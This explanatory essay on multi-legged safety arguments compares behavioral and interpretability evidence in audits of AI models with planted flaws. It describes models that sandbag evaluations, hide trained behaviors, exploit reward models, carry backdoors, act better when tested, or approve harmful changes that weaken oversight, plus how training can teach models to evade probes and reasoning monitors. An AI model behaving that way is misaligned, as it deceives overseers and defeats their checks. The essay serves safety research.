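The reply to the other counterexamples is weaker. Bloomfield and Rushby say that reviewers would reject a safety case with no support for one hazard before calculating an average. That is reasonable, but it relies on reviewers to catch the problem, since the formula would still give 90%. They call the example with ten smaller claims contrived, because an argument should divide naturally and confidence in each part should reflect its size. They offer no experiment or historical study showing that the results are trustworthy,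 which was Graydon and Holloway's main request.

The formula for diverse evidence can give less confidence than one source of evidence alone. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. If the reviewers are only 90% confident in the sideclaim that the two methods are diverse and independent, confidence falls to about 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby comment that diversity adds little here, but 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone.

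Unlike in Littlewood and Wright's reversal, nothing here has made the tests less believable. The multiplication counts the main claim as false whenever the two methods are not independent, even though the reviewers could still rely on the testing. If their confidence is 99.5% when the methods are independent and 95% when they are not, the weighted average is about 99.1%.

Multiplying doubts can also make a pair of legs look too strong, even if they are independent, by counting the assessor's initial confidence twice. Suppose the assessor was already 80% confident before seeing either result, so the odds against the claim were 1 to 4. Testing alone would bring the odds to 1 to 19, and static analysis alone to 1 to 9. Both of these figures include the original 80%, so Bayes' theorem requires dividing by the initial odds once:

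(1/19 × 1/9) / (1/4) = 4/171.

This is a doubt of 2.3%, more than four times the 0.5% that multiplying gives. Multiplying also understates the doubt in Littlewood and Wright's first example when the specification and oracle have no link. Verification alone leaves 12.3% doubt and testing alone leaves 6.6%. Multiplying these gives 0.8%, but the model gives 3.2% for the pair.

For cases with complicated links, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend drawing a belief network like Littlewood and Wright's. Theirs also contains a specification and an oracle that may be wrong, though they admit the probabilities are made up. In their example, an incorrect program has a 33% chance of passing its tests. They then add a check that the specification is clear enough for testers to work out the right results from it, and allow testing only if the specification passes. This reduces the chance to 13% and slightly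 increases the chance that a correct program passes. The evidence about the specification makes the program's test results more informative because the oracle is less likely to be wrong.

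## Do interpretability and behavioral tests catch different flaws in AI models?

AI researchers now run experiments similar to the earlier software experiments on inspection and testing. They train a flaw into a model, keep it secret from the auditors, and then compare the auditors' conclusions with what they planted. Reading a model's activations is roughly like reading a program's code, and examining its outputs is like testing the program. Each flaw may be revealed by internal evidence alone, by behavioral evidence alone, by both, or by neither. Because the researchers know which flaws they planted, they can count those that neither kind of evidence reveals, which an auditor of an ordinary model can't do.

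In an early example from 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of auditors found this hidden objective. The techniques in the 2025 study included both sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label, and behavioral methods, such as making the model write the user's side of a conversation. The number of successful teams therefore doesn't show which kind of evidence was necessary. The audit also included no harmless models, so it could not measure false alarms.

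### Two sandbaggers and three harmless models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include harmless models. The experiment, led by the UK AI Security Institute, concerned sandbagging, in which a model performs below its true ability on a test. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to decide which were sandbagging and on which tests. To prove that a sandbagger had the hidden ability, the red team trained it to perform well whenever its input contained a secret password.

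The table shows the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was a sandbagger. To win, they had to give at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each harmless model, so they probably exaggerated their confidence.

| Model | What the red team did | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained it to sandbag on many kinds of test | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Trained it to sandbag only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
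| Baobab | Harmless, but overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes, which are simple classifiers run on a model's activations. The team trained the probes on the difference between a model's activations when it was told to play an honest character and when it was told to play a dishonest one.

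Behavioral evidence failed to expose Cedar, a large model that the red team had trained to reproduce the output probabilities of a much smaller one. Its mistakes therefore looked like those of a genuinely weak model. The blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts, and changing the prompt improved its scores less than it improved those of some harmless models. The probes indicated deception, with clearly raised scores on many tests, and no other model had such consistently high probe scores. But the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, and recommended Cedar as the only model fit for deployment.

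The opposite happened with Oak. The blue team noticed that it repeatedly failed to use its tools, and one prompt raised its hacking score by eight percentage points, so they estimated a 75% chance that it was sandbagging on that task. The probes did not help. When the team tested them by instructing Oak to underperform, the deception scores did not rise, so the team sensibly ignored the probes. Their verdict on Oak was correct partly by luck, because they were most suspicious of its results on a set of reasoning problems, where it was not sandbagging.

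Each method therefore detected the sandbagger that the other missed. An auditor who rejected every model that either method flagged would have caught both sandbaggers, but would also have rejected all three harmless models. An auditor who rejected only models that both methods flagged would have caught neither sandbagger. With only two sandbaggers, this split is weak evidence that the methods complement each other. If each method had an independent 50% chance of detecting each sandbagger, the same kind of split would occur one time in eight.

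Both kinds of evidence also gave false alarms about Baobab, a harmless model. An automated transcript reader reported strong evidence that it was sandbagging, partly because some of Baobab's calculations were nonsense. The red team had trained Baobab to use double negatives in the hope of setting off the deception probes, and this worked. Agreement between internal and behavioral evidence is therefore not enough to show that a model is deceptive, since a harmless peculiarity can affect both.

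The rules may have favored the probes, because they let the red team train its models to defeat the kinds of behavioral checks it expected but not to defeat internal detectors. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work that succeeded in training models to defeat such detectors. A developer that used a probe's score in training might accidentally do the same, which would make the probe less useful as an independent check.

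### Training the suspects

In phase two, the blue team had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They fine-tuned a model on one correct answer to a test question and checked whether its score on the whole test rose. A sandbagger's score should rise a lot, because it already has the ability. Cedar's did, and the team changed its verdict on that model.

The same technique would have exposed Oak, but the team ran out of time to try it on the hacking challenges. When Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. During the game, the team had trained Oak only on other tasks. This didn't raise its hacking score, and the team became less suspicious of it. So although the extra evidence had corrected one mistake about a sandbagger, it misled the team about Oak.

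This technique is a behavioral test of an altered model. It requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but not interpretation of them. It also produced false alarms: Baobab improved by ten percentage points on a set of science questions, and so did a trusted reference model on reasoning problems. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A developer who only wants to measure a model's full ability can train every model this way without first deciding which are suspicious.

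After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried more internal methods, now knowing which models were sandbagging. Probes trained to detect sandbagging gave higher scores on Cedar for some tests but did not detect Oak. Sparse autoencoders showed features related to errors and refusals in both sandbaggers. However, on the same tests, the most active feature in the original, harmless Llama model was related to explaining why it could not fulfill an unethical request, which a blue team might easily have mistaken for a sign of sandbagging.

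The blue team did much better in an earlier trial game with five simpler models. Using only behavioral methods, they caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms. The red team had trained one of the sandbaggers on answers from a model they had told to underperform, and the mistakes were sometimes obviously deliberate. How well behavioral testing works therefore depends heavily on how the red team creates the flaw.

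### Adding internal tools to a behavioral audit

Two sandbagging models are too few to estimate a detection rate. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 flawed models, four for each of 14 behaviors. The behaviors ranged from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers instilled each behavior with either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behavior, using either a milder or a stricter method.

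The auditor, an AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished every investigation with ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an investigation as successful if any guess was right. Every model had a planted behavior and the scoring didn't penalize wrong guesses, so the success rates don't measure false alarms.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The additional tools that helped most were behavioral. Success rose to 58.0% with a tool that had a second AI model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. It was 53.2% with a similar tool that made the audited model write users' messages, and 51.6% with one that supplied the first words of the audited model's answers.

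The internal tools included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. On models that had learned their behavior from documents and received the milder training against admitting it, the five internal tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. The behavioral tool with plain-text openings raised it to 86.6% on the same models. On models with the stricter training, the internal tools lowered the agent's success rate by an average of about four percentage points.

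The agent could always talk to the model as well, so these figures measure what an internal tool adds to a behavioral audit and not what it finds alone. Sheshadri and colleagues chart the success of every tool on every model, but they do not count how many flaws only one kind of tool revealed. Two of their examples at least show how the overlap can vary:

- One model was skeptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 investigations by conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the behavioral tools each led to success in 15, so this flaw was visible to both kinds of evidence.
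- Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. None of the internal tools helped. When the agent made the model write users' messages, many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behavior in 14 of 16 investigations.

The regulation example shows why researchers should compare interpretability with strong behavioral tests before concluding that a flaw is visible only from the inside. The sparse autoencoder seemed to reveal something that ordinary conversation had mostly missed, but it revealed nothing beyond what better behavioral tools found.

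The agent sometimes had the right evidence and still failed. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. The agent also misread behavioral evidence when summaries of conversations with another model described its growing enthusiasm, which the agent mistook for excessive agreement with the user. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* reports the related difficulty that effective audits of language models needed some hint about where the flaw would appear.

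Extra tools also took the agent's attention away from other work. One was a set of 50 summaries from Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations based on prepared scenarios. With these summaries, the agent found a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 by conversation alone. But it found an unusual concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 by conversation alone. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and many pursued suspicions they got from the summaries.

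Separate audits would avoid this problem. Suppose one agent uses only conversation, another also has the Petri summaries, and they pool their findings. From the rates above, at least one would discover the deference about 74% of the time and the concern for animals about 97% of the time. Two agents using only conversation would discover the deference about 46% of the time and the concern for animals almost 100% of the time. These estimates treat the four versions of each behavior as equally hard to audit, which probably makes the pairs look somewhat better than they are. Petri is a behavioral tool, so auditors can get part of the benefit of diversity without looking inside the model.

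*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a newer method that combines features of internal and behavioral methods. It uses small additions to a model that train it to report what it has learned. This requires access to the model's weights, but the evidence is what the model writes about itself. With this tool, the investigating agent did substantially better on AuditBench than with any earlier tool, internal or behavioral.

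### When a model's explanations mislead

An internal tool may find a flaw that the auditor could have discovered by asking the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to distinguish such flaws from those that questioning would miss. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those pieces. Some models learned to explain their decisions accurately, some learned to give false explanations based on different information, and some received no training in explanation.

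An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. In some cases it also received the model's explanations or the output of a tool that examines the model's internals. The most successful tool was relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the decision. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with margins of error of about two points.

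| Evidence | No training in explanation | Accurate explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Decisions and explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Decisions and sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Decisions and a search for fitting rules | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Explanations were the best evidence when they were accurate and worse than no evidence when they were false. Relevance patching was about equally useful in all three cases. Agents that read the false explanations often included the wrong information in their guesses about the rule, but agents that used relevance patching did not do so significantly more often than chance. The two methods therefore had different weaknesses, which is what an assessor would want from a second source of evidence.

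The last row shows the results of a conventional program that searched for decision rules consistent with the ten decisions and took a majority vote among them. Without any internal access, the program did almost as well as relevance patching when the explanations were false, which makes the internal tool look less impressive. However, the program knew what form the rule would take, and an auditor of a real model would not.

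Zhong and colleagues also derived a limit on what internal evidence can add. If an auditor makes the best possible use of all the evidence, then

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I),

where I is the information that the internal reading provides about the model's next decision beyond what the earlier decisions and explanations already provide. If the reading only repeats what the auditor could learn from behavior, I is zero and so is the gain. A gain of ten percentage points requires I to be at least 0.02 nats, which is only about 3% of the information in an evenly balanced yes-or-no decision. The formula therefore rules out any benefit from a redundant tool, but it does not guarantee much from an informative one.

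Most of the internal tools seem to have provided little new information. For one scenario, Zhong and colleagues examined why a tool gave some pieces of information higher scores than others. With relevance patching, more than half of the variation in scores depended on whether the hidden rule used that piece. The logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, mostly showed what the model was reading rather than what it was using to decide. About 2% of the variation in its scores depended on whether the rule used the piece, and nearly half depended on which piece it was.

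Internal evidence helped most when behavioral evidence was scarce. When the agent saw three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching improved its predictions by about ten percentage points, except when explanations were accurate. This improvement shrank as the agent saw more decisions. The experiments measured how well an agent could predict ordinary decisions, so they do not show how often either kind of evidence would reveal a dangerous flaw.

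### How readable a planted flaw is

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that the success of interpretability tools depends greatly on how researchers plant the flaw. They trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the quirk appeared about equally often in each version.

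Activation oracles identified the peculiarity 41.1% of the time on average. They identified it 10.8% of the time when it came from data mixed into a model's original training, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise, and 16.3% of the time when a model had learned it by imitating another flawed model's answers. Two models can therefore behave almost identically on the relevant prompts while the peculiarity is much harder to detect from one model's activations than from the other's.

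The design of this experiment made it very unlikely to find an overlap between internal and behavioral evidence. Szablewski and colleagues checked that an investigator who read the models' answers to unrelated questions would seldom guess the peculiarity, and they excluded a group of models for which the investigator guessed too well. Almost every success therefore came from internal evidence alone. But an auditor who happened to ask for dinner suggestions might have quickly noticed the preference for Italian food.

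The next table brings together the results that can be divided into the four groups.

| Audit | Internals only | Behavior only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, phase one | Cedar | Oak | None | None |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, two described cases | None | Praise for Anthropic researchers | Skepticism about regulation | None |
| Szablewski and colleagues, activation oracles | About 41% | Almost none, by design | Almost none, by design | About 59% |

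The first row counts a flaw as found if the evidence pointed to it, whether or not the team believed that evidence. The blue team did not believe the evidence about Cedar, so Cedar would move to the last column if the row counted only what the team concluded. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the cases in the second row because a tool made a difference, so they are not a fair sample of the 14 behaviors. No row supports a general estimate of how often both kinds of evidence miss the same flaw.

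### From planted flaws to natural ones

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find by examining a model's internals. Researchers normally add them by briefly training the model on one subject, and *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that the resulting changes are concentrated in a small part of the difference between the old and new weights. Comparing the two versions helps a great deal, as Szablewski and colleagues also found, but the auditor of a new model may have no unflawed version to compare it with. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also measures how much internal tools help an agent predict a model's behavior, but it leaves open whether gains on planted behaviors carry over to natural ones.

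Other features of these experiments make planted flaws harder to find with behavioral tests. The AuditBench models were trained not to admit their behavior, and Cedar was trained to fail exactly as a weaker model would. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model without such training might have to reason about when and how to underperform, and an auditor could perhaps read that reasoning in its output. Comparisons based on planted flaws could therefore overstate the value of internal evidence for two separate reasons.

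AuditBench also contained a flaw that nobody had planted. When Sheshadri and colleagues searched 11,060 investigation transcripts for unexpected behavior, they found that some models often added an invented user reply to the end of their own answers. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts, almost all from models with the stricter training. They traced it to a mistake in the training data, corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Behavioral evidence was enough to find this flaw. The researchers compared activations with those of the original model only for three of the corrected models, so nobody knows whether an internal tool would have caught the flaw.

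Developers who audit their own models face the same gap in knowledge. Anthropic searched Claude Mythos's activations for unspoken signs of test awareness, and anything it found would count as "internals only." If it found nothing, the signs might be absent or the tool might have missed them. Anthropic also audited a model with such representations suppressed. Bad behavior that appeared only after the suppression would be a joint discovery, because neither an ordinary test nor the activations alone would have revealed it. A system card that reports such findings can show that one method found something another missed, but not how many flaws both missed.

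In principle, an auditor could estimate that number from the overlap between two audits. Suppose internal analysis finds six flaws, behavioral testing finds five, and three flaws are on both lists. Internal analysis found three of the five flaws that testing found, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the flaws, there are ten in total. The two audits found eight of them, so both missed two.

This calculation assumes that flaws behavioral testing can find are no easier to find by internal analysis than other flaws are. If the model has ten more flaws that neither method can detect, both lists will stay the same, and the auditor will still estimate that two flaws remain when there are twelve.

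## A two-legged argument about an AI model

Audits of planted flaws show what each kind of evidence can miss, but a developer also has to argue that a particular model is safe to use. Suppose a company uses an AI model to review changes to the software that monitors its other AI agents. The company worries that the model has a hidden goal of weakening human oversight and might approve a harmful change on purpose. In its safety case, the company claims that the model would deliberately approve fewer than one in 1,000 of the harmful changes it reviews.

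The claim needs more detail before anybody can assess it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that reviewers could not tell whether the "AI model" in DeepMind's claim included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" extended to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The company should therefore specify the model version, its tools, the code it reviews and the date when the claim expires. The claim needs an expiry date because developers keep improving their models, sometimes by adding abilities that a safety case says are missing.

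The limit of one in 1,000 is also a choice. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) explain that a developer can make a strong claim with less confidence or a weaker claim with more confidence. The company could claim that the model never approves a harmful change on purpose, but no number of tests could show this.

### What each leg assumes

For the behavioral leg, testers insert weaknesses into 3,000 past changes and ask the model to review them. Whenever the model approves a change, a grader decides whether it overlooked the weakness or let it through deliberately. Suppose the grader finds no deliberate approvals. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of finding none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. As with the reactor tests, the evidence leaves a doubt (α) of about 0.05 if the leg's assumptions are true.

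This leg assumes that the tests resemble real use, including that the model behaves the same way in both, and that the grader recognizes a deliberate approval. The first assumption can be false even if the model hides nothing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

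For the interpretability leg, researchers train a probe to detect the hidden goal from a model's activations. They develop it on models they have deliberately given this goal. In trials on other such models, the probe detects the goal 95% of the time and hardly ever raises a false alarm. It finds nothing in the company's model. An assessor who initially thought the goal was as likely to be present as absent would now have a doubt of 0.05/1.05, or just under 5%.

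This leg assumes that the signal the probe measures would appear if the company's model had the goal. The assumption is false if the model represents the goal differently from the models used to develop the probe, or has no stable representation of it. Dung and Mai (2025) mention in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that some interpretability methods might fail for lack of a stable representation.

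A safety case should set out the support for these assumptions separately from the test results. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, recommends distinguishing the argument that a risk is under control from the arguments for trusting the evidence. Readers could then see whether the company uses the same evidence to justify trusting both the grader and the probe.

### How much the second leg adds

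Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that the behavioral leg's assumptions are false and a 30% chance that the interpretability leg's assumption is false. By Bloomfield and Littlewood's formula for one leg, the limits on doubt are

behavioral leg: 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.24

interpretability leg: 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.335.

For both legs together, the limit depends on r, the chance that both sets of assumptions are false:

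doubt ≤ 0.05 × (1 − r) + r.

If the assumptions are independent, r is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and the limit is 0.107. The table shows how the limit changes with the overlap.

| Chance that the interpretability assumption is false, if the behavioral assumptions are | Chance that both are false (r) | Limit on doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| 30% (independent) | 6% | 10.7% |
| 50% | 10% | 14.5% |
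| 75% | 15% | 19.3% |
| 100% | 20% | 24.0% |

The behavioral leg alone gives a limit of 24%. Adding the interpretability leg cuts this by more than half if the two legs' assumptions are independent, but leaves it unchanged if the assumptions overlap fully.

Nobody has measured these inputs for a real model. Audits show how often a tool misses flaws that researchers planted, but the 30% represents doubt about whether a natural goal would look like a planted one. The overlap is even harder to estimate, so the assessor has to consider what could make both sets of assumptions false at the same time.

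### Mistakes that both legs could share

Both legs depend on how someone defines the fault. Suppose the company defines weakening oversight as disabling a monitor. The graders look for this, and the researchers use the same definition when they create models for developing the probe. If the company's model instead approves changes that produce so many false alerts that staff stop reading them, both legs may miss the fault.

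DeepMind's safety case shows how such a premise can be wrong. In it, DeepMind argued that a model would need both exceptional stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. The external reviewers replied with two accidents in which a faulty change got past ordinary controls without any stealth. In 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss was below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which was losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths. But an auditor who looked only for stealth would miss this kind of harm in both transcripts and activations. The reviewers recommend that outsiders work out for themselves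 how a model could cause harm and then compare their answers with the developer's.

The two legs may also learn from the same examples. If the graders practice on the models that the researchers used to develop the probe, both may learn to recognize only the kind of sabotage in those models. Szablewski and colleagues found that a tool can detect a flaw planted in one way but miss the same flaw planted in another. The company should try the graders and the probe on models that another team has made with a different training method. If people labeled the examples, someone else should relabel a sample without seeing the original labels.

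The two legs can also fail together if they use the same prompts. If the researchers record activations only during the 3,000 tests, both legs rely on those tests to bring out the hidden goal. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training failed to remove a "backdoor," which made a model misbehave only when its prompt contained a particular trigger. If no test contains the trigger, the model will behave well and the probe may have nothing to detect. The company could reduce this risk by running the probe on a random sample of real reviews.

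The legs can also share errors through their AI judges, because the grader and the tool that describes activations in words may both be language models. Even leading models from different developers often make the same errors, so the company should have people check a random sample of both judges' decisions. Barrett and colleagues also used language models in place of the experts who estimate confidence in parts of a safety case. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but a panel of related models might underestimate the overlap between the legs because it misses the same things as the judges.

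A single team may interpret both kinds of evidence as supporting the conclusion it hopes is true. Hawkins describes this confirmation bias as a common criticism of safety cases and cites the official report on the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006, which found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. The six reviewers of DeepMind's case each read it alone before discussing it, to avoid influencing each other.

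OpenAI has begun to give different questions to different outside teams, signing agreements with four assessors in November 2026. Apollo Research will investigate whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, whether the models have tried to, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Goodfire will analyze the models' internals. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they lack the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised. The teams may still share some mistakes, because they all depend on OpenAI for models, data and documentation.

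Training can make both sets of assumptions false at once. If the company penalizes the model whenever the grader or the probe detects sabotage, the model may lose the hidden goal, or it may keep the goal but learn to behave well in tests and represent the goal in a way that the probe cannot detect. Dung and Mai similarly warn that representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations to control its behavior, might make a model better at deception, especially in combination with training.

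To avoid a related problem, OpenAI's proposed guidelines say that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Otherwise, training could teach the model to hide its intentions from people who monitor that reasoning. The company could similarly keep the probe's results out of training and reserve a second probe for the final assessment. It would also have to avoid training many models and choosing the one with the best probe score, since this too favors models that the probe cannot read.

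A rough calculation shows how much these precautions could help. Suppose that half of the 20% doubt about the behavioral leg comes from mistakes that would also undermine the interpretability leg, and that the other causes are independent. Then r is about 12% and the limit on doubt is 16.6%. Collecting enough evidence to reduce α from 5% to 1% would lower the limit to 13.1%. Halving the chance of a shared mistake would lower it to 12.0%, with no additional tests.

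### When a perfect record is suspicious

An AI model, unlike a reactor program, might behave better because it is being tested. Anthropic and OpenAI both take this possibility seriously. OpenAI's guidelines advise developers to track whether models recognize tests and to set thresholds that would block further progress, but they do not show how often models change their behavior because they recognize a test.

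Whether a perfect record is suspicious depends on how many mistakes an honest model would make. Suppose the assessor expects an honest model to overlook about one inserted weakness in 1,000. It should then overlook about three in the 3,000 tests, and has only a 5% chance of overlooking none. Suppose also that the assessor's whole 20% doubt about the behavioral leg is that the model recognizes tests and reviews them with special care, in which case it would overlook none. If the model catches every weakness, the chance that it recognized the tests becomes

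0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83.

If the other figures stayed the same and the two legs' assumptions were still independent, the limit on doubt for both legs would be about 29% instead of 10.7%. If the assessor expected only one honest mistake in 10,000 reviews, a perfect record would be unsurprising, and the chance that the model had recognized the test would rise only to 25%. So a few honest mistakes can make a behavioral test more convincing, if the grader can tell that they are honest.

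The company could check whether the tests resemble real use by comparing the model's mistakes in each. If human reviewers find that the model overlooks several weaknesses per 1,000 in ordinary work but none in the tests, the two probably differ. The reviewers would have to examine changes of similar difficulty, because real changes may be harder to review than those in the tests.

In an argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a very low score would be suspicious. A model that fails every test of stealth might lack the ability or might be hiding it. DeepMind's reviewers objected that its safety case did not rule out such hiding, which is called sandbagging.

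Reading the model's activations could help distinguish these explanations, but it would make the two legs less independent. Suppose the company uses the internal readings to confirm that the model does not recognize its tests. The behavioral leg's assumptions might then have a 10% chance of being false if the readings are reliable, and a 43% chance if they are not. If there is a 30% chance that the readings are unreliable, the overall chance that the behavioral leg's assumptions are false is still 20%. But r becomes about 13%, and the limit on doubt rises from 10.7% to about 17%. Comparing tests with real use would avoid this dependence.

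### What recent AI safety cases say about confidence

The few attempts to put numbers on AI safety cases have mainly shown how much evidence such cases would need. Barrett and colleagues examined part of an argument that a model could not help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to be true, so 95% confidence in the overall claim required about 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95).

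Barrett and colleagues doubt that assessors could justify such high figures, especially for judgments about the future. They leave open whether diverse arguments for the same claim could help, but the example above suggests that two legs would not be enough at these levels of doubt. Even with independent assumptions, the formula supports only 89.3% confidence, and seven components at that level would give about 45% overall.

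The external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case decided not to calculate an overall confidence in it, because they thought the argument first had to be logically sound. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, lacked exceptional stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that matters in deployment, that the model lacked this ability in real use. They also considered how much more likely each test result would be if the claim were true than if it were false, but found the exercise more useful than its results.

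*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a later safety case, for a company called RobotCorp, that includes a version of DeepMind's argument. This case does not include a confidence calculation either. The paper describes it as too immature for figures on confidence and remaining doubt, partly because nobody has yet gathered the evidence for its new branches. The paper also finds that the case does not adequately define "stealth" or "basic situational awareness," so two legs that used these terms could share a mistake about what they mean.

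Such arguments have so far made little use of interpretability. Lee and colleagues list behavioral and mechanistic evidence as separate types, but they cite more than 25 core references for behavioral evidence and only six for mechanistic evidence.

Dung and Mai examined dependence more directly, though between methods of making models safe instead of between pieces of evidence that they are safe. They considered seven methods and seven conditions that might make a method fail, such as a sudden jump in ability or an early tendency to deceive. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model all fit easily into current training, and they shared almost all of their weaknesses. Representation engineering had a different pattern of weaknesses, which Dung and Mai regard as support for including interpretability among several layers of protection.

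Dung and Mai suggest combining representation engineering with debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Their summary says that representation engineering avoids debate's other weaknesses, but their detailed analysis lists one of these for both methods: a model may behave well in training and dangerously in new situations. They call their analysis exploratory. Also, r can't be calculated from a list of shared weaknesses, because it depends on how often each condition occurs and how likely each method is to fail when it does.

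Bloomfield and Rushby recommend developing a separate theory for each useful combination of evidence. For software, such a theory might explain which kinds of fault a certain type of testing detects and which others static analysis would catch. For AI models, it would have to predict which hidden goals affect behavior in tests, which produce a readable internal signal, and which do neither. The audits described earlier are far from providing such a theory.

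Developers have begun to adopt safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. The company's proposed guidelines cover reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but not deployment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and used several layers of protection to reduce its dependence on any one. These layers help less if they fail for the same reasons. For example, OpenAI's monitoring works better when a model states its intentions in its reasoning, so training that made a model less open about its intentions could weaken the monitoring as well.

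DeepMind's reviewers also argued that no amount of testing the finished model can justify using it in high-risk settings without evidence about the developer's processes and organization. Both legs in the example above examine the finished model, so the company would still lack the "production excellence" that British nuclear inspectors require. Some of OpenAI's guidelines, such as reviewing training data by hand and keeping tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, could provide evidence of this kind.

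### Where the comparison with reactor software fails

Unlike the designers of a reactor protection system, the company has no complete specification, so its grader has to judge each case. Its interpretability leg is also weaker than the proof leg in Bloomfield and Littlewood's model. If internal evidence could prove that the goal was absent whenever its assumption held, the limit on doubt for independent legs would be 7.2% instead of 10.7%.

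The way people use a model is also less stable than the demands on a reactor. A safety case applies to a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The company can define its context narrowly, but its engineers may start using the model for other code or give it new tools. The 3,000 test reviews would then no longer represent how the model is used. Testing also takes more running time when tasks are longer. If each task took a day, 3,000 of them would need more than eight years of running time, although many copies could run in parallel.

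Random testing is also poorly suited to a model that pursues a goal. Statistical tests assume that demands are drawn at random, but such a model might behave well in thousands of ordinary reviews and wait for one that matters. If many copies of the model have the same goal, they might all act on it in the same circumstances. A low average failure rate would then be weak evidence about the largest possible harm.

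Finally, no developer can credibly claim that a large AI model is perfect, as Littlewood and Rushby's method requires of one channel. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. Testing cannot justify the claim either, because a model that deliberately approved one harmful change in 100,000 would have a 97% chance of passing all 3,000 tests.
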